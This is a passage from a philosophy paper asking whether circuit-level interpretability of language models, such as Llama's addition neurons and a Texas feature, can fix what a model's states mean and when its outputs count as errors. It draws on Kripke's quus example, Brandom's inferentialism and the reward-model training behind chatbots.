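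### Which outputs are errors

Even if we know which links count, a role might not determine which function a circuit computes. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", where

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5 otherwise

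A person asked for 68 + 57 answers 125. A sceptic replies that the correct answer, given what the person meant by "+" before, is 5. The person's earlier answers all fit both addition and a function that gives 5 for these numbers.

A circuit can be stronger evidence against this sceptic than a list of answers. To compute quus, a model would need some component that responds to numbers of 57 or more and switches the answer to 5, and researchers can search for one. Feucht and colleagues' description of the neurons that do much of Llama's addition includes no such component.

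But the circuit doesn't exclude every alternative. These neurons represent a sum as a set of angles that are the same for 14 and 114. On their own, the neurons are consistent with both ordinary addition and a function that gives only the remainder after division by 100. Other parts of the model have to determine how many hundreds there are. In the experiments with months, Llama sometimes gave a total exactly 100 too high. The error is in these neurons if they compute the full sum, but in another part of the model if they compute only the remainder.

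The harder part of Kripke's problem is that a rule determines what people should answer, and they sometimes answer wrongly. Llama gets some sums wrong. We could describe it as a model that adds but sometimes makes mistakes, or as a model that perfectly computes a slightly different function. Knowing the whole circuit doesn't help us choose, because the circuit explains the wrong answers as fully as the right ones.

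Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training gives internal states functions, and these functions could supply a standard of correctness. Most sums in Llama's training texts are presumably correct, so by that standard 95 is the right answer to 36 + 59 and 85 is an error.

Søgaard notes an ambiguity in this idea. Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, but developers also select models for their capabilities, and these two standards can conflict. Suppose a text contains the homework of a pupil who always forgets to carry, with 36 + 59 = 85 on one line and 47 + 25 on the next. A model that continues with 62 has made a good prediction, even though the correct sum is 72. Whether 62 is an error depends on which function we attribute to the model, and nothing inside the model determines which function that should be.

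We can use a more modest notion of error when two parts of a model disagree. When Llama added correctly but named the wrong month, the error occurred in converting the number to a month. But we can say this only because we already know which month is correct.

### From transitions to commitments

Brandom distinguishes what thinkers do conclude from what they ought to conclude, which extends the problem of error from arithmetic to all thought. A Texas feature can raise the score of "Austin" without committing the model to anything.

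Arai and Tsugawa nevertheless think that Brandom's theory suits language models better than its rivals do. They emphasise what he and Sellars call material inference, such as inferring "This is a fruit" directly from "This is an apple", without the premise that all apples are fruit. They see a close fit because language models learn such inferences from use and have no built-in rules of logic.

They look for norms in the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. If r is the reward, x the prompt, y₁ the preferred response and y₂ the other, this reward model minimises the average of

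−ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the reward is 2 for the preferred response and 1 for the other, the loss is about 0.31. With the rewards reversed, it is about 1.31. Further training then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher rewards without moving too far from its original behaviour. Arai and Tsugawa interpret low rewards as sanctions, of the kind by which a community enforces its norms.

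The training does introduce a difference between what a model says and what people want it to say. But the formula includes only the raters' preferences, not their reasons. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the training pushes the model toward the wrong one. Arai and Tsugawa partly accept this consequence, because they hold that truth for a conversational model depends on agreement between it and its users. They point out that if every training text described apples as rainbow-coloured, the model would probably come to believe it. Anyone who thinks such a model would be mistaken needs a standard of truth beyond agreement.

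Feedback of this kind also applies to whole responses. Even if it makes a chatbot answerable for its claim that Austin is the capital of Texas, it doesn't follow that the Texas feature is itself a commitment. Brandom gives priority to whole claims, and a feature for Texas is at most part of one. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge a related tension between Brandom's theory, which deals with separate propositions, and language models, which compute with continuous vectors.

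Søgaard argues against giving chatbots a special status, and the argument applies here too. Suppose a model already performs so well that fine-tuning on conversation leaves its weights unchanged. The original and the chatbot are then identical, yet only the chatbot would have the status that comes from human feedback. Søgaard finds this absurd when the status is the ability to refer, but it is less absurd for norms. A forged banknote may be physically identical to a genuine one, but only the genuine one obliges anybody to accept it. If commitments work the same way, even a complete map of a model's circuits would not show whether the model has them.

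### Which contents a role can separate

Although different contents can share a role, roles can also distinguish contents that have the same referent. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once had different beliefs about each and didn't know they were the same. If a model has a feature for each, and one supports conclusions about dawn and the other about dusk, its circuits distinguish two ways of thinking about the same planet. A theory based only on reference would have to treat them as the same.

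The table sorts the main cases by whether a role can distinguish two contents, with and without the role's links to the model's input and output words.

| Contents to separate | Role inside the model | Role with links to words | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The morning star and the evening star | yes | yes | none |
| A rabbit and the word "rabbit" | yes, if legs and syllables have separate links | yes | none |
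| Texas and California | only if their other links differ | yes | none |
| AND, and OR with true and false exchanged | no | yes | none |
| Our Texas and its twin | no | no | where the training texts came from |
| Addition with errors, and a function that includes the errors | no | no | a standard of correctness |
| A tendency to infer and a commitment | no | no | a practice of holding the model to what it says |

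The entries about Texas and California and about logic depend on the words keeping their usual meanings. Someone who also reinterprets the words, as Putnam did, can reopen the question in both cases.

None of the failures in the lower rows supports the view that the Texas feature is only an association. The feature in the twin model refers to a different place, but it enters into the same inferences as ours, so if one works as a concept, the other does too. Circuits are the right kind of evidence for whether a state contributes to many conclusions in a way that depends on what accompanies it, because that is a question about processing. The objections bear on the further claims that the feature is about Texas in particular and that the model can be right or wrong when it uses the feature.
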